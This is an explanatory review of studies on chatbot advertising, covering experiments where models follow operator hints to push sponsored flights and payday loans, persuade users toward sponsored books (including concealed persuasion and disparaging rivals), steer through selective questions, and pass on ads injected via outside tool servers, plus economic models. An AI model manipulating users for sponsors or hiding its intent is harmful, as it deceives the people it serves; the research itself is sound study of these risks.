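These were faults in the first version of the replication, and Maier and colleagues fixed them. But even the final numbers depend on which judge scores the replies. For the same 1,000 replies about flights, one judge counted 47% as sponsored recommendations, another 65% and a third 71%. Changing the judge can therefore change how many models exceed 50%, but it probably wouldn't eliminate a gap as large as the one between Grok and Claude.

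### A short request that nearly removes the effect

Maier and colleagues then tested four sentences, none longer than 30 tokens, that a user could add to the flight request. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsor.

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
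| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The paper's title credits the table, but the last request also tells the model to pick the cheapest flight. Telling the open-weight models to pick the cheapest flight without asking for a table worked almost as well, so the table may add little. A request for a table alone would have tested this.

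The results suggest that the models favor the sponsor mainly when the user hasn't said what they want. When the user asks for the cheapest flight, the models nearly always follow that request over the operator's hint. Saying what you want is easy when flights differ mostly in price. It is harder for someone choosing a laptop or a hotel who wants the assistant's judgment because they don't know which features matter.

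Telling the model in the system prompt to act only in the customer's interest worked less well, lowering GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26% in the replication. In the original study, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsor more often after such an instruction, sometimes in over 90% of trials. Maier and colleagues conclude that one sentence from a user can do more than the website's operator can. But only the user's sentence named a clear rule, and the operator could also delete the line about sponsors.

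They see teaching people to make such requests as the strongest available defense. The requests are easy to make, but users have to suspect a problem first. Many people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment never got around to switching back from Bing, so a defense that requires effort in every conversation may not spread far.

Maier and colleagues didn't test the defense on payday loans and don't expect it to help there. Someone who asks what to do about the rent isn't comparing products and may not realize that the assistant is selling one. The researchers see safety training as the only remedy for this case. The two OpenAI models promoted payday lending in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a search for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so they could include warnings against such loans. The researchers checked 30 replies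 from their keyword counts and put the error below 2%, but even with no errors in 30 replies, the true error rate could be almost 10%. The promotion rate would still be very high with that much error.

### What the tests say about real products

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models were only following instructions, which is usually what people want from AI. It argues that the test isn't evidence that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini steers its users. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that a rich traveler might happily pay more for a better airline.

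The objection about quality is fairly weak. The researchers chose the sponsors at random, so the sponsored airline would be the better one only about half the time, and it cost over twice as much. The objection about instructions is right about ChatGPT's ads, because OpenAI sells them as separate units. Wu and colleagues tested what a model does if its operator asks it to favor sponsors, and there is no evidence that OpenAI asks this of its models.

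The tests show that an operator could steer users by adding one sentence to a system prompt they can't see, and that most of the tested models would comply at least some of the time. ChatGPT's users therefore depend on OpenAI's policy and the separation of its systems, since they can't count on the model to refuse. Many shops and travel sites build assistants on other companies' models and write their own system prompts, so their users depend on the sites in the same way, even if they subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude.

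The evidence is also aging. The newest commercial models in Wu and colleagues' study date from late 2025, and the replication added only open-weight models from 2026. Later models could be better or worse, since the more advanced models favored users more within the Claude and Gemini families but less within the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

### Ads that reach the model from outside

Ads can also get into an assistant's answers without the assistant's company selling them. Assistants increasingly call outside services to search or shop, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined 101,363 publicly accessible servers that use the protocol and found evidence of ads on 579 (0.57%). In most cases where they could tell who had inserted an ad, it was the server's operator. Only 9.3% of the 6,499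 ads they examined carried an explicit label such as "Sponsored".

These ads are still rare, but they go into the text the model reads before it answers, so an assistant with no ads of its own, such as Claude, could pass one on as an ordinary recommendation. Pouryousef and colleagues didn't test how often this happens.

Models don't favor sponsors by default. Earlier experiments that Pouryousef and colleagues cite found that AI agents are less likely to choose an item labeled "Sponsored". *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* by Wadi and Ma (2026) reports that this reluctance weakens when the system prompt says that the agent works for a booking platform. The operator's role seems to matter even when the prompt doesn't ask the agent to favor anyone. The reluctance helps users only if the model can recognize an ad, which it often can't if fewer than one in ten ads is labeled.

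### Steering through questions

An assistant can also influence a choice through the questions it asks before recommending anything. Suppose a sponsored pair of shoes is waterproof and a rival pair is lighter. If the assistant asks only whether the user wants waterproof shoes, the sponsored pair will look like the better match, even if the user cares more about weight.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a simulated shopping agent in 40 cases. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of them. The agent chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% of the time after questions targeted to favor the sponsor. The targeted questions made the outcome worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none. Merely mentioning the platform's commercial incentive changed no choices.

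The shoppers were simulated and the cases were few, so the size of the effect may differ for real people. But the method would be hard to detect, because each question is reasonable and the final recommendation fits everything the user has said. A label on the recommendation would reveal the sponsor but not the question that the assistant left out.

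## Experiments on what users choose and notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether users follow sponsored recommendations and whether they recognize them, since users who do may be able to protect themselves. The study had 2,012 American eBook readers choose a book through a search engine or a chatbot. When the chatbot argued for sponsored books, 61% picked one, and few noticed that it was steering them.

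### Five versions of a bookshop

Salvi and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance. Participants browsed a catalog of 5,495 real Kindle books, priced from $2.99 to $10, and picked one to receive afterward. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books they saw to be sponsored. The researchers compared five versions of the shop.

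| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | A search engine put them at the top of each page, without labels | 22.4% |
| Chat placement | A chatbot showed them first but described every book neutrally | 26.8% |
| Persuasion | The chatbot also tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Labeled persuasion | The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
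| Concealed persuasion | The chatbot tried to persuade people without letting them notice | 40.7% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

Moving the sponsored books from a search page into a chat raised their share by only 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Telling the model to argue for them added another 34.4 points. Most of the increase therefore came from the model's arguments for particular books rather than from the chat format.

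The ads that ChatGPT and Copilot show below their answers are closer to the chat placement version, because the answer doesn't promote them. OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, which let a business's own agent talk to the user, are closer to labeled persuasion.

The experiment may understate the effect of placement, though. Sponsored books barely benefited even from the top of the search page, a position advertisers pay a great deal for on real sites. The participants had signed up to choose one book, so they may have looked further down the page than a hurried shopper would.

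Each chatbot user talked to one of three American models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) or two Chinese ones (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The researchers found no significant differences between the models within any version, but in the flight-booking tests Claude favored sponsors much less often than Grok did. Models may have been less likely to avoid promoting the sponsored book because it was no worse or more expensive on average. With only about 80 people per model in each version, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences.

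### How the models persuaded people

Salvi and colleagues looked for eleven sales techniques in the 1,207 conversations in which the model was trying to persuade. In the ordinary persuasion version, models used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 percentage points more often and wrote 67 more words about them on average. They rarely made claims about a sponsored book that the catalog showed to be false.

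The models also talked down the other books, adding caveats or warnings 55 percentage points more often and giving flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. These two techniques had the strongest statistical link with choosing a sponsored book. The researchers didn't vary the techniques themselves, so the link may partly reflect differences between conversations. For example, a reader who was easy to please might have drawn more enthusiasm from the model and been more willing to accept its suggestion.

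Suppose someone asks for a mystery novel. The chatbot writes a paragraph on why the sponsored one suits them, gives three others a line each and warns that the fifth starts slowly. Everything it says may be true, but a reader who saw a "Sponsored" label on the first book still wouldn't know that the chatbot had undersold the other four. Qiu and Mei thought a label would not reveal this kind of framing.

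When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the models nearly stopped giving unsponsored books flat descriptions. They also tailored their praise to the reader about half as often. Sales of sponsored books fell as a result, but were still much higher than with neutral descriptions.

### Who noticed

After choosing, participants said whether the system had seemed biased or had promoted anything, and if so, which books. The last column of the table combines the two answers, with a zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

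| Version | Noticed bias | Share of named books that were sponsored, among those who noticed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labeled persuasion | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Most people didn't notice the persuasion, but those who did could usually say which books the chatbot was promoting. When the persuasion was concealed, people reported bias about as rarely as those whose chatbot used no persuasion.

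In the labeled version, 60% of participants reported no bias, even though the researchers had warned them that the chatbot would promote some products and had labeled those products. Many of them probably saw the labels but didn't think of a labeled promotion as bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered the label without applying it to the chatbot's advice. The 35% score therefore doesn't measure how many people saw the labels.

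*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a study of political persuasion in which people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and 97.8% of them recalled the label afterward. The label did not make the chatbot less persuasive. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale with the label and by 12.6 points without it.

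### Whether the label protected anyone

In the book experiment, the share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the result doesn't show that labels are useless. The researchers also ran the labeled version about two weeks after the unlabeled one, so the two groups may have differed slightly from the start.

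Even with a 15-point drop, users would have chosen sponsored books far more often than they did with neutral descriptions. That is fairly good evidence that a label can't undo most of the effect of a chatbot's sales talk, at least for a small purchase.

More specific warnings may do better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade reduced persuasion, although the AI label had not. Salvi and colleagues came close to disclosing intent when they warned people that the chatbot would promote some products. But knowing that someone is trying to change their minds can help people defend views they already hold, and they are more likely to have views on a policy than on five unfamiliar novels.

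### The book or a dollar

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in each version, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had really convinced people, because those who had only given in to pressure would have been quick to take the money.

But the choice also shows that most people cared little about the book. About two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot nearly everyone took the cash when the researchers offered $2. Accepting a suggestion is easy when the result is worth less than a dollar to you. Someone buying a laptop might resist more, though they might also rely more on advice because laptops are harder to compare.

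The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions, by 3.2 points with chat placement, and by an insignificant 1.2 points with search.

The five points are a share of all participants, but only people who had kept their book could give it up. In the unlabeled persuasion version, about 152 of 404 people had kept it, and 26 of them, or one in six, now took the dollar, compared with about one in thirteen in the search version. (A few people switched from the dollar to the book.) In the labeled version it was about one in seven, even though those people had known about the sponsorship all along. The explanation afterward described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which evidently affected them in a way that the labels hadn't.

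### How far this measures harm

Sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored books were on average neither better nor worse than the others, and the model's sales talk is the only good explanation for their success. But for the same reason, the experiment is weaker evidence about harm. Someone who takes a sponsored book instead of another that matched their request may enjoy it just as much.

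The loss depends on how well people choose without help. Suppose a reader would get $9, $7, $6, $5 and $3 of enjoyment from five suggested books. The last four average $5.25, so if she can recognize her favorite, she loses $3.75 of enjoyment on average when steered to one of the others. The persuasion moved about 34 of every 100 people, so the average loss would be about $1.30 per shopper. If readers can't tell from a description which book they will like, they choose no better than at random and lose nothing on average by being steered.

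The experiment can't show which case is closer to the truth. People in the persuasion version were about as confident in their choice as the others, and about as likely to say they would read the book. But they gave these answers before reading it, and after a chatbot had praised it.

Real sponsors aren't chosen at random. An ad auction that gives weight to relevance could pick a product that suits the user better than average, and persuasion might then help the user. It could also pick a product with a high profit margin, because its seller can afford to bid more. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, the sponsored ticket cost more than twice as much as the other one. If a chatbot could sell overpriced tickets as effectively as it sold books, the harm would be hundreds of dollars per person. But people notice a price more easily than the quality of a novel they haven't read, so the 61% isn't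 a reliable estimate for flights.

### Ads written into ordinary answers

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), published in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*, studied people who were using a chatbot for general help, unlike Salvi and colleagues' participants, who had come to choose a product. Tang, Sun and colleagues built a copy of ChatGPT's interface and software that inferred each user's interests, demographics and personality from the chat. The software picked a product related to the topic, and the model worked it into the answer. Someone planning a trip to Seoul might see a travel brand in the itinerary.

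The experiment's 179 participants used a version of the chatbot with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49.15% of participants noticed no ads. Many had seen the product mentions but didn't think of them as advertising. Similarly, Salvi and colleagues' participants may have seen labels without thinking of bias. Very few people in the chatbot experiment clicked on the disclosure, and some asked the chatbot about the ads instead.

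Participants rated answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, perhaps because naming a product makes an answer more concrete. When the ads were disclosed, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Once they knew about the ads, they called the practice manipulative and deceptive.

In the book experiment, labels hurt people's opinion of the chatbot much less. Participants rated the overall experience 4.03 out of 5 with labels and 4.16 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants in the experiments answered different questions, and an experience can be pleasant even if the chatbot isn't trustworthy. People also expect a shop to promote products, but someone asking for help with an itinerary may find an ad intrusive. Tang and colleagues had only about 60 people per group, so the exact size of their effects is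 uncertain.

### What a label does to trust

Qin, Lin and Zhang (2026) found a similar loss of trust in their experiment, *When AI advertises*. According to the summary in *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), users trust the AI less when a product they explicitly seek carries an ad disclosure, because they see the AI as less neutral. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect. The loss of trust is notable because relevant ads should bother users least.

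Suppose someone asks for noise-canceling headphones, and an assistant recommends the pair it would have chosen without any advertiser. The maker has also bought an ad, so the recommendation carries a label. The label could make the user trust the service less and buy a worse pair. The user's doubt is still reasonable, because they can't tell whether the assistant recommended the headphones for money.

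People can trust a chatbot less and still follow its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that flattered its users. A banner warning of flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals and competence, by 0.18 and 0.11 standard deviations, and made them a little less likely to return, but it didn't change how much the chatbot influenced them. If ad labels work the same way, they will lose the company some goodwill while doing little to protect users.

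Warnings that expose particular tactics have a much larger effect on trust. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics to its users. People who used the interface rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among those without it, a gap of 0.84 standard deviations. The chatbot had a hidden incentive, so the distrust was warranted.

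In the experiment, both groups also trusted AI in general less after learning about the incentive. An assistant that steers its users could therefore reduce trust in competitors that don't.

People may also tell an assistant less if they think it will use the information for ads. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users by the research company Zappi, in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalization once an assistant had ads. Less personalization could make the answers worse even if no advertiser influenced them, but the survey covered only what people expect to do.

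### Where readers prefer the ad

In *LLMAdBench*, released in September, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the position of ads. They matched each of 258 conversations with a short ad, placed before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared two versions at a time, with and without a label on the ad, and answered six questions, including which version read more naturally, which seemed less manipulative and which they preferred overall. This produced 18,576 judgments.

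The researchers turned the overall preferences into a score for each position. The four scores add up to one, so a position that people neither favored nor disliked would score 0.25.

| Position of the ad | Score without a label | Score with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.235 | 0.208 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

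Dividing one position's score by the sum of both positions' scores gives how often people with a preference chose it over the other. When ads were labeled, they chose an ad after the answer over one late in the answer about 59% of the time (0.364 ÷ 0.616). When ads were unlabeled, they chose the late position about 56% of the time. The label reversed the preference, though both majorities were modest.

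Unlabeled ads read more smoothly as part of the answer, but people prefer labeled ads to come after it. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that people liked answers with hidden ads but disliked the practice once they knew about it. A company that tested only unlabeled ads could conclude that users want ads blended into the text.

The label also affected the conflict between users and advertisers. Without a label, people preferred the late position but said they would be more likely to click on an ad after the answer. With a label, the position after the answer came first for both preference and likelihood of clicking. A labeling rule could therefore give companies a business reason to keep ads out of the answer, as ChatGPT and Copilot already do.

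Participants in Ai and colleagues' study compared texts generated from other people's questions. Every version contained an ad, so their answers show where people would rather have an ad, but not whether they accept ads at all. The clicks were also hypothetical, because the researchers asked participants which ad they would click on if they had to choose one.

The study also gives a reason to distrust tests that use AI models in place of people. Eight leading models judged the same pairs and matched the human answer only 44% to 50% of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of the two versions, the models gave inconsistent answers in 31% of cases on average. Microsoft relied on a model to judge the relevance of Copilot's new ads. Relevance may be easier to judge than placement, but these results strengthen the case for checking such judgments with users.

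### What this means for disclosure rules

Labels are still worth requiring. In the book experiment they roughly doubled the score for detecting promoted books, and users can't choose to avoid a sponsorship, or complain about it, if they don't know it exists. But requiring only a label would have left most of the steering in place. Compared with chat placement, persuasion raised the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points without a label and 29 with one.

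Such a rule would also cost sellers little. When persuasion was labeled, 55.5% of people bought sponsored books, compared with 40.7% when it was concealed. A company that wants sales would do better to have its chatbot promote products with a label than to make the promotion too subtle to notice. It could follow the rule and still steer a large share of its users toward paying sellers.

Labeling ads can also put honest companies at a disadvantage. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, people rated a chatbot with hidden ads above one without ads, but trusted the chatbot with ads less when it disclosed them. If regulators don't find and punish hidden advertising, a company that labels its ads may lose users to one that doesn't. Enforcement is difficult because most users won't notice hidden ads and so won't report them.

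Salvi and colleagues suggest stronger rules that would separate recommendations from commercial aims, require independent audits of system prompts and model behavior, and limit the sales techniques that shopping assistants may use. Of these, their results best support separation. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, people chose the sponsored ones only slightly more often than chance. OpenAI's promise of answer independence is a voluntary form of separation, and it addresses the part of advertising that most changed people's choices in these experiments. A legal requirement would need auditors with access to the system, because users in the concealed version of the experiment could hardly tell that anything was wrong.

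## Economic models of advertising, subscriptions and mixtures of the two

The experiments show that a chatbot can move people toward sponsored products. Incentives determine whether a company would profit from this and whether subscriptions or competitors would stop it. Economists study these incentives with simplified models of a company and its users. The models don't reliably predict the size of real effects, but they make clear which assumptions a conclusion requires.

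### Sending people to the wrong shop first

Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, model a company that guides people to shops, as a mall, a magazine or a search engine does. Each user would prefer one of two shops but can't tell which, while the company can. Every visit takes effort, and the amount varies from user to user. The company earns money from visits and chooses how often to send people to their preferred shop first. Users know how often it does this before they decide whether to use it.

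If the company first sends a user to the shop they like less, it gets an extra visit, because the user then goes on to their favorite. But users who find visits burdensome will stop using a service that wastes their time.

Suppose the cost of a visit ranges evenly from $0 to $1 among 1,000 people. A visit to the favorite shop is worth 80 cents to them and a visit to the other shop 20 cents. The favorite is an organic result, which earns the company nothing, and the other shop pays 50 cents per visit. If the company always shows the favorite first, 800 people use the service. Only 200 of them, those with costs below 20 cents, also visit the paying shop, so the company earns $100. If it shows the favorite first only half the time, 600 people still use it and 400 visit the paying shop. The company has lost a quarter of its users and doubled its revenue. (It can't usefully go below half, because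 users would then do the opposite of what it recommends.)

The result changes if the company also earns money from the favorite.

| Revenue per visit to the favorite | Revenue per visit to the other shop | Total if the favorite always comes first | Total if it comes first half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 cents | $100 | $200 |
| 50 cents | 50 cents | $500 | $500 |
| 50 cents | 30 cents | $460 | $420 |

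If people range evenly from those who find visits easy to those who find them hard, the company misdirects people only when it earns more from the shop they like less. If most people find visits easy, few of them leave, so misdirection is profitable more often. A search engine that earns nothing from organic results is in the first row.

More useful ads don't necessarily reduce the temptation. In this example, the company would make the same choice if the paying shop were worth 70 cents to users instead of 20, though users would lose much less by being sent there first. In their general model, Hagiu and Jullien find that more useful ads can either strengthen or weaken the temptation.

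The model assumes that users know the accuracy. If they couldn't observe it, the company could keep lowering it without losing anyone, so no accuracy above one half would last. Accuracy is harder to observe in an AI answer than in a page of links, because readers can't see what the assistant left out.

Hagiu and Jullien give two further motives for misdirection. Misdirection brings visitors to less popular shops, which makes those shops more willing to join, and it sends shops more casual visitors, which pushes them to lower their prices. The published version, *Why do intermediaries divert search?* (2011), gives only the basic motive and the price motive. Lower prices could offset some of what users lose from misdirection.

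### What fees and competitors change

Charging users an entry fee makes each of them more valuable, so the company has more to lose by annoying them. Under Hagiu and Jullien's main assumptions, a fee makes misdirection less likely but doesn't rule it out. A search engine that people can bypass needs at most two versions, a free one that is right half the time and a paid one that is always right. The free version earns money from extra visits, and its faults give people a reason to pay.

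In *Search Diversion and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013), two platforms offer content that users want and decide how often to show them an ad first. A new competitor reduces how often this happens if users see the platforms as close substitutes, but can increase it if the platforms differ more.

The second result is surprising, but it follows from how many users are close to leaving. Suppose a monopolist serves 80% of possible users, and a slightly higher ad load would drive away 4 percentage points, or one in twenty of its users. A competitor enters, and each platform now has 50%. The same increase would drive away only 2 points, or one in twenty-five of a platform's users, because anyone whose tastes are a little closer to one platform is also further from the other, so fewer users are close to switching. Each platform therefore has slightly less reason to limit its ads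 than the monopolist did.

This can't happen if the monopolist already serves everyone. It then loses nobody when it shows slightly more ads, and a competitor makes it more careful about adding them. Google, with 89% of US searches, looks more like a monopolist that already serves everyone.

When the platforms can also charge for access, competition has no effect on how often they put ads first. They choose the frequency that gives the largest combined gain to themselves, the advertiser and the user, and compete through the fee. Platforms that charge a positive fee interrupt users less than free ones do, while those with a negative fee, such as free extras, generally interrupt them more. Hagiu and Jullien contrast *The New York Times*, which charged readers and showed a moderate number of ads, with the free and much more intrusive Forbes site. The two publications differ in many other ways,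 so the comparison is only an illustration.

### When a good result takes the ad's click

An ad on a search page often sells the same thing as the organic result beside it, unlike an ad in the shop model, which interrupts someone on the way to what they want. White (2013), in *Search Engines*, models this competition between ads and organic results. A monopoly search engine charges identical merchants a fee to appear, and users learn what a product is worth to them only after they search. The fee determines how many merchants advertise, which determines the price of the product.

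The search engine can only collect fees if its advertisers make a profit, so too much competition among them reduces what it can collect. But if their prices are too high, people stop searching. White's formula for the advertisers' profit margin accounts for both effects.

(Price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ (sensitivity of searching + sensitivity of buying)

Suppose a 1% price rise reduces searching and buying by 2% each, and the product costs $60 to supply. The search engine then admits two advertisers, and the price is $80, a margin of 25%. An ordinary monopolist that ignored the effect of price on searching would choose a 50% margin and charge $120, while strong competition would bring the price down to about $60. Users can therefore pay higher prices in shops even when the search results are good.

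Better organic results can raise or lower the prices advertisers charge. If the search engine invests in quality, more people use it, and it can let advertisers charge more without losing too many searches. Some or all users may be worse off as a result. But if higher quality means listing shops that pay nothing, those shops compete with the advertisers and prices can fall. White also finds that a monopolist chooses its quality to suit people who are undecided about searching, rather than its users as a whole. In an earlier version, *Search Engines* (2008), the monopolist holds quality back even when improving it would cost nothing.

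Competition does not necessarily solve this problem. Taylor (2013), in *Search Quality and Revenue Cannibalization by Competing Search Engines*, finds that search engines competing for clicks can all settle on low quality, again even when improving quality costs nothing. The example from the start, in which a better organic result cut revenue per search from 25 cents to 15, shows why. If two search engines split 100 searches equally at 25 cents per search, each earns $12.50. If one improves its results and its revenue falls to 15 cents per search, it has to win more than 83 of the 100 searches to earn more than before. Loyal users are harder to win over, and Taylor finds a ceiling on quality when users are loyal.

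Brin and Page's warning therefore doesn't depend on monopoly, but it does depend on organic results and ads being substitutes. This makes it weaker for advertisers with something new to offer, for whom Brin and Page made an exception.

Search engines also compete with websites for advertisers. *Integration and Search Engine Bias* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2013) finds that this competition biases a search engine against sites that show many ads, even if it doesn't own any sites. But Google sells the ads on many such sites, which gives it a reason to favor them, so its overall incentive is hard to predict.

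### Too many ads or too few

A practice that is bad for users may still be good for society, because shops and advertisers gain too. Hagiu and Jullien find that some misdirection can benefit society, since users ignore what their visits are worth to shops. In *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (2005), the classic treatment of the question, Simon Anderson and Stephen Coate weigh the annoyance of ads to viewers against their value to advertisers and find that a market can supply too many ads or too few.

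If an ad is worth 10 cents to an advertiser and causes the viewer 6 cents' worth of annoyance, showing it produces a net gain of 4 cents. A broadcaster might still leave it out because it can charge more per ad when it shows fewer. If the annoyance were worth 12 cents, showing the ad would produce a net loss of 2 cents, but a broadcaster whose viewers had no alternative might show it anyway. The number of ads alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a broadcaster shows too few or too many. Someone who cares only about users would reject even the first ad, unless it paid for something users wanted.

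### One platform with several plans

Ji and colleagues model a single AI platform that jointly chooses each plan's quality, number of ads and price. Quality can mean a better model, more reasoning or a higher message limit, and each increase in quality costs the platform more than the last.

A user's type is the amount they would pay for one unit of quality. Suppose types are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the platform can't tell which type a user is. It has to let users choose from a menu of plans, so improving a cheap plan makes it more attractive to people who would otherwise buy an expensive one.

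A type's virtual value accounts for this. If the platform adds a unit of quality to the plan for type 0.4, it can charge those users 0.4 more. But 60% of users have higher types, and the platform has to lower their prices to stop them from switching to that plan. It loses 0.6 for every 0.4 it gains, so the virtual value is −0.2. When types are evenly spread, the virtual value is 2 × type − 1.

If supplying quality *q* costs *q*²/2, a platform that relies on subscriptions chooses *q* to maximize

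virtual value × *q* − *q*²/2

The platform's best *q* equals the virtual value when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Type 0.8 gets quality 0.6, while type 0.4 gets nothing. This is wasteful, because quality 0.4 would be worth 0.16 to the type 0.4 user and cost 0.08 to supply. The platform withholds it to avoid having to lower the prices of its better plans.

Now suppose the platform puts ads on this user's plan. The ads bring in 0.3 for each unit of quality, because a better assistant understands people better and can match ads more accurately. They also spoil 30% of the quality, for instance by making the advice less reliable. What remains is the effective quality. The platform maximizes

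−0.2 × 0.7 × *q* + 0.3 × *q* − *q*²/2 = 0.16*q* − *q*²/2

It therefore supplies quality of 0.16, which the ads reduce to 0.112 for a user who previously had no service.

This example shows only how ads widen access. Ji and colleagues' other main results require an ad-free plan, which the platform wouldn't offer with these figures because ads would be profitable on every plan.

### Who pays for the wider access

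One of Ji and colleagues' illustrations does include an ad-free plan. At full intensity, ads reduce quality by 60%. They bring in 0.2 per unit of quality, plus an amount that doesn't depend on quality. The lowest quarter of users get no useful service, the next 42% get service with full ads, the next 18% see some ads, and the top 15% see none. The table gives values for three users, calculated from the model's formulas. Its arrows show the change from a platform that sells only subscriptions to one that also sells ads.

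| User's type | Ads | Effective quality | Price | User's gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Full | 0 → 0.05 | 0 → 0.02 | 0 → 0.004 |
| 0.75 | Some | 0.50 → 0.24 | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.06 → 0.04 |
| 0.9 | None | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.16 → 0.12 |

The user of type 0.9 sees no ads and gets the same service as before, but pays 7% more. The platform can raise this user's price because the lower-tier plans have become worse, which makes switching to one less attractive. The user in the middle pays less than half as much as before for about half the effective quality, and is worse off overall.

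In this example, users' losses total about four times their gains, leaving users as a group with 17% less than before. The platform gains more than users lose overall. Ji and colleagues prove that the combined gain to users and the platform rises whenever their conditions for an ad-free plan hold, but the people paying more can still be worse off.

They also predict that if each showing of an ad becomes more profitable, ad-free plans will become more expensive and plans with some ads cheaper. Someone could check this as ChatGPT's ad business grows, though competition and the cost of computing would also affect its prices.

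### Limits on advertising

In 2026 US Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors. Ji and colleagues study a limit on ad intensity for everyone and find that a moderate limit can be better for users than a ban or no limit.

| Limit on ad intensity (maximum 1) | Total gain to users |
|---|---|
| 0 (a ban) | 0.0417 |
| 0.78 | 0.0490 |
| 1 (no limit) | 0.0316 |

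A moderate limit on advertising makes the cheaper plans more useful. This gives subscribers to better plans a stronger alternative, so the platform has to charge them less. If the limit is too tight, ad revenue no longer covers the cost of quality in the cheapest plans, and their users lose service.

But this example is extreme, because ads at full intensity spoil 90% of quality. In the earlier example, where they spoil 60% and some users get no useful service, tightening the limit slightly would reduce users' total gain. A complete ban would raise it by about a fifth, but users who get service only because of ads would be worse off. A regulator would need to know which situation it faced. Ad intensity in the model is also abstract and doesn't correspond to a particular number of ads per conversation.

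### Cheaper computing

As computing becomes cheaper, the platform provides better service. Ads take away more value from a better service, so the platform shows fewer of them on plans that have ads. No user sees more ads than before, and nobody is worse off.

Total ad revenue can rise even when more users see no ads. In the illustration with 60% spoilage, halving the cost of quality increases the share of users without ads from 15% to 22%. But it also doubles the quality of the plans with full ads, which makes those ads more valuable, and total ad revenue rises by about 13%. The increase is smaller if each improvement in quality adds less to the value of an ad than the one before. In an example of this from Ji and colleagues, halving the cost raises ad revenue by 3.6%.

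A company's ad revenue can therefore grow without the company showing people more ads. When OpenAI reports higher ad revenue, it would help to know the ad load as well.

### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes the platform is a monopolist, and this assumption matters most for the higher price of ad-free service. A ChatGPT subscriber who dislikes a price rise can switch to Claude, and OpenAI can't make Claude worse to keep them. Ji and colleagues made a limited check with competition and still found that the prices of ad-free plans and plans with some ads moved in opposite directions, but the check doesn't determine how competitors would set prices in response to each other.

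The model may also overstate how much ads benefit poorer users. In the model, the poorest users get nothing from a platform without ads, but ChatGPT had a free plan before it had ads, and Claude has one now. Companies offer free plans for reasons the model leaves out, such as finding future subscribers. The benefit to poorer users therefore depends on how much ads improve the free plan, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to determine that.

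In the model, users also know how much harm the ads do and pay less for a plan that has them. But most people in the e-book experiment didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them. If users don't notice the harm, they won't pay less for the plan, and the platform loses one of its reasons to limit the harm. Users would then gain less than the model implies. They can also overestimate the harm, since a label can make people distrust an answer that no advertiser influenced.

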